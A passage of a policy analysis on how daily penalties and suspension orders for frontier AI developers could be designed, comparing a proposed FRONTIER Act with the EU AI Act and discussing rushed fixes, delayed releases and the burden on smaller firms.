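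The FRONTIER Act gives developers less protection than that. After suspending a model, the department would have to decide on the developer's objection within 30 days of receiving it. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic suggests a safer version, in which emergency measures expire after a set period unless a court upholds them.

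### Will developers rush the fix, or leave?

A developer facing a daily penalty may settle for a quick patch. The order can guard against this by requiring the developer to pass a test, such as a break-in attempt by outside experts, rather than install a particular tool. If the patch later fails the same test, the regulator can charge for the days since the original deadline. The European Commission has a weaker version of this power for AI models, since it can reopen a closed case when the measures it requested prove ineffective.

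Developers might also respond by leaving Europe or releasing models there later. A daily penalty alone would rarely justify leaving. If a fifth of Larkfield's €10 billion turnover came from the EU, it would give up about €5.5 million a day in sales to avoid a maximum penalty of €1.37 million a day. It might leave if complying with the safety rules cost too much, but a smaller penalty would then keep it in Europe only by letting it pay the penalty instead of complying.

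Late releases are more plausible. The law is working as intended when a developer delays a model to finish its safety tests, but if the developer delays because it can't tell what the regulator will accept, Europeans lose a useful product for no gain in safety. Charging daily penalties only after a specific order reduces that uncertainty, because a developer knows before releasing a model that it will get a deadline before it owes a daily penalty. It could still be fined for skipping a required test.

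Whether penalties fall hardest on smaller developers depends mostly on whether the law sets them as fixed sums or as shares of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's rules for "large" developers could apply to a company with revenue of just over $50 million in three years, or about $46,000 a day. The maximum penalty of $1 million a day would be 22 times that company's daily revenue, but about 0.5% of Anthropic's. The company would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI in those three years, so it would have rich backers. A court could impose less than the maximum.

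Percentages of turnover work better, as long as a fixed minimum doesn't override them. For a model provider with a turnover of €50 million, 3% is €1.5 million, but the AI Act allows a fine of up to €15 million because the higher figure applies. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act's general penalty rules use the lower figure instead, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. A daily penalty limited to 5% of average daily turnover would cost the €50 million provider at most about €6,850 a day.

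Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for aiming frontier rules at large AI companies instead of at particular models or uses. Anthropic has proposed thresholds that combine computing power with revenue or research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, these would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A smaller company could still build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for that to fall and suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense.
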